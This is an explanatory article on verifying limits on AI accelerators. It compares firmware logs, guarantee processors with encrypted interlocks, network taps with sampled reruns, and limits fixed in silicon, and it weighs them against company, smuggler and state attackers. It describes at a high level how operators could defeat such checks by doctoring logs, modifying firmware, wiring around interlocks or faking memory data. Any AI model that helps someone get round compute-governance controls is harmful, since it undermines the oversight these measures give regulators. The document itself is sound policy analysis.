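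A domestic regulator also doesn't have to rely on the certificate alone, because it can fine a company for lying, question its staff, reward whistleblowers and check its electricity bills. For a large company, the chance that an employee will report a doctored log may be a stronger deterrent than anything in the chip. Ansari recommends adapting existing performance counters for near-term domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate.

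However, GSP-RM is large, changes every few weeks and runs on a proprietary chip, which Petrie and Aarne note may be harder to audit than a dedicated processor. Ansari reports that the RAND Corporation found the H100's security features don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack. These problems seem manageable for a usage log at an American cloud company under American law, but they are much more serious for a chip in another country, where the regulator can't question anyone and the operator can take the chip apart.

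### The case for a guarantee processor

A certifier could ignore most of GSP-RM if the rule didn't depend on it. The guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne propose for counting operations could also enforce a bandwidth cap, using a component on the data path that they call an interlock. Even if the accelerator's firmware switched on all 18 NVLink connections, the interlock would count the bytes and hold back anything over the limit. The code could be a token bucket, short enough to publish and to prove correct with modest effort.

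The interlock could also control which chips work together:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will communicate.
2. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of its approved partners, either from a stored list or from an outside authority, which can also set a bandwidth limit.
3. Each one creates a secret key for the session and sends it, encrypted, to those partners.
4. The interlocks encrypt all the data with these keys, so an unapproved chip on the same network receives only noise.

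Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3 percent of its computing power, and encrypting its PCIe traffic would take about 0.5 percent.

They consider the network card the most promising place for an outside group to add an interlock, because operators can replace the card without redesigning the GPU. An interlock there could limit traffic between servers, but it couldn't enforce the 400 GB/s cap from the earlier examples, because NVLink traffic between GPUs in the same server doesn't pass through the network card. Enforcing that cap would require an interlock in or beside the accelerator that can handle 900 GB/s, and adding one would probably require Nvidia's help.

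An attacker could bypass the interlock with a wire, so the design also has a secure enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion and disables the accelerator, for example by discharging a capacitor into the chip. Either kind must release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, about as much as a small electric heater, without leaving an opening for tools. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the top rating under the FIPS 140 standard, and think states could probably break into even the best current enclosures.

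They put the cost of developing a working version at $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of assembling them. As a rough guide, they suggest the system could add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of a data centre without being a significant burden, or 5 percent if regulations require it. One percent of a $10 billion data centre is $100 million, so installing the system could easily cost more than developing it. They think deployment could take two to four years if the parts fit existing hardware easily. A prototype exists, but it measures power consumption and doesn't control the flow of data.

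Certifiers would still have to confirm that no data can get around the interlock and that the manufactured processor matches its published design. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning chips chosen at random, or using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority when they disagree.

They would also have to check who can change the rule. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if enough members of a fixed group have signed it. With five members and a threshold of four signatures, no single government could change the rule or block an urgent security fix. Nvidia can't offer a customer in China a similar safeguard while it is the only party that signs the firmware.

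The design suits a bandwidth cap better than a usage log. The interlock can count bytes without relying on the accelerator, but it can't observe the arithmetic inside the accelerator. To log that, the guarantee processor would have to rely on the accelerator's own counters or repeat some of its work. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the processor about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power, enough to recheck roughly 0.5 percent of the calculations. If a developer misreported 1 percent of a million calculations, random checks of 0.5 percent would include about 50 of the false ones, enough to expose the cheating. But the processor has to read the data from the accelerator's memory, and a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake that data.

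Critics can fairly object that this approach replaces trust in one chip with trust in another. Ansari also points out that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much the accelerator would slow down if all its data went through one. The survey rates the design "requires R&D". Even so, rival experts would find it much easier to agree about a small, open processor than about an H100.

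### The case for checking from outside the chip

Rival states might refuse to rely on any chip that the other side could have influenced. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* starts from that assumption. In this working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, each country distrusts any chip it didn't make itself, even after an inspection. The proposed system therefore monitors the cables around the accelerator instead of depending on the accelerator's firmware.

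1. The operator groups its AI servers so that their only connections to the outside run through monitored cables.
2. Optical splitters copy the light in these cables to simple devices called network taps. The taps calculate hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the other country, the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data. It can't substitute something more innocent, because the hash would change.
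4. The data goes into a sealed computer room at the operator's site. Computers from both countries rerun the AI work there, check that it produces the recorded output and check whether the rules allowed it.
5. Only a short result in an agreed format leaves the room.

For a chatbot, the recorded traffic would include the questions and answers. Rerunning a sample could show which model produced the answers and whether the agreement permits that model and use. Cankaya argues that totals such as the amount of computation in a training run reveal too little to stop a state from secretly developing AI. The system can't certify the 400 GB/s cap, because traffic that stays within a group of servers never reaches a tap. For the same reason, monitoring a large training run would require drawing the boundary around the whole cluster or building much faster taps.

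Random sampling works better here than in laboratory tests because the verifier chooses samples of real work after the operator has done it. The operator therefore can't comply only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did. If 3,000 random samples are all clean, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that violations make up less than 0.1 percent of the recorded work. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, however, 0.1 percent of the work is as much as 200 GPUs do.

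An operator might also run work that never appears in the traffic. To detect this, the verifier can compare the recorded work with what the hardware could have done. If a group of servers could have produced 10 million words in an hour and the record shows only 6 million, the operator has to explain what the chips did the rest of the time. The verifier can also have the operator fill the servers' memory with random data, which erases any hidden model, and then check that the data is there by requiring the operator to return pieces of it quickly.

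The system relies heavily on physical security instead of trusted chips. Guards and cameras have to make sure nobody rewires the taps, and sensors have to detect hidden radio signals. Inspectors examine the splitters and other analog parts, which are simple enough for both sides to understand. Each country still has to trust its own computers in the sealed room. The operator also has to record details that affect rounding, such as how many requests a chip processed together, because otherwise even computers that haven't been tampered with could get slightly different answers.

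Cankaya aims for a system that countries can install on existing hardware within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1 percent of the hardware's cost. Nobody has built the whole system, and the draft describes its own analysis of possible attacks as under-developed. A software bug or a cosmic ray could also cause a mismatch, so the parties would need an agreed way to investigate before accusing anyone. The biggest obstacles may be political. A state would have to let a rival install equipment in its most important data centres, and the rival would still need another way to find undeclared ones. The system would also only detect violations, not prevent them.

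### Limits fixed in silicon

Nvidia could avoid most of this complexity by making a chip with eight NVLink connections instead of 18. No update, setting or stolen key could switch on the other ten, because their circuits wouldn't exist. A certifier could review the design once, then cut open a few chips at random to confirm that the factory followed it. The certifier would still have to deal with PCIe, but GSP-RM would no longer matter for NVLink.

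The disadvantage is that nobody can revise the limit. The United States dropped interconnect speed as an export criterion after only a year, and chips stay in use much longer than that. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but a limit that seems strict when engineers design a chip may do little a few years later. If governments relaxed the limit, owners would have to replace their chips to benefit.

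A compromise is to put a loose limit in silicon and a stricter one in firmware. If the chip had 12 connections and the firmware allowed eight, an attacker who defeated the firmware would reach 600 GB/s instead of 900. Petrie and Aarne consider a similar idea for the guarantee processor, a minimum set of rules that no update can remove. They warn that nobody could repair a flaw in this set without the users' cooperation, and that it is hard to choose how strict to make it.

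Another option is to fix the licence check in hardware and let a regulator change the terms for issuing licences. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across a chip. Each block stops part of the chip from working unless it receives a valid, signed licence. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for defences against physical attacks. Customers who feared a remote off switch in the H20 would also have good reason to reject this design, since withholding licences could disable the chip.

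### Matching the approach to the adversary

Ansari divides likely attackers into commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. Companies mostly attack the software, for example by modifying firmware, disguising one kind of job as another, or exploiting flaws in the code that checks licences. Ansari thinks existing techniques, such as secure boot and signed firmware, can in principle address these attacks. For a company under the regulator's own laws, a review of existing firmware combined with fines and electricity records is probably enough.

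Ansari doesn't place smugglers in this scheme. A smuggler may have no more technical skill than an ordinary company, but the smuggler's customer can take a chip apart in a country that won't cooperate with the regulator. Smuggling is therefore closest to the middle group, for which Ansari considers voltage attacks and measurements of a chip's power use realistic. Network taps and tamper-evident seals don't help if inspectors can't find the data centre, so the chip has to enforce the rule by itself, through a silicon limit or a guarantee processor in a tamper-responsive enclosure.

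That protection doesn't have to be unbreakable. If removing the cap adds $5,000 to the price of a smuggled chip, a physical attack that costs $6,000 per chip isn't worthwhile. A software flaw is much more dangerous, because using it on another chip costs almost nothing once somebody has found it.

A state can afford the specialised laboratory equipment needed to edit a chip's circuits, but Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Sabotage during design or manufacturing is a greater danger because one change can affect every chip. The vendor's home government has the best opportunity for sabotage, and the government that owns the chips has the best opportunity for physical attacks, so the two governments need different assurances about the same hardware.

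For states, Ansari recommends aiming to detect tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of trying to make it impossible. Guarantee processors that several countries inspect during manufacture could help detect it, as could Cankaya's network taps, but both require regular access to the data centres. If a state refuses that access, only a silicon limit, of these options, would still have much effect, and only on imported chips.
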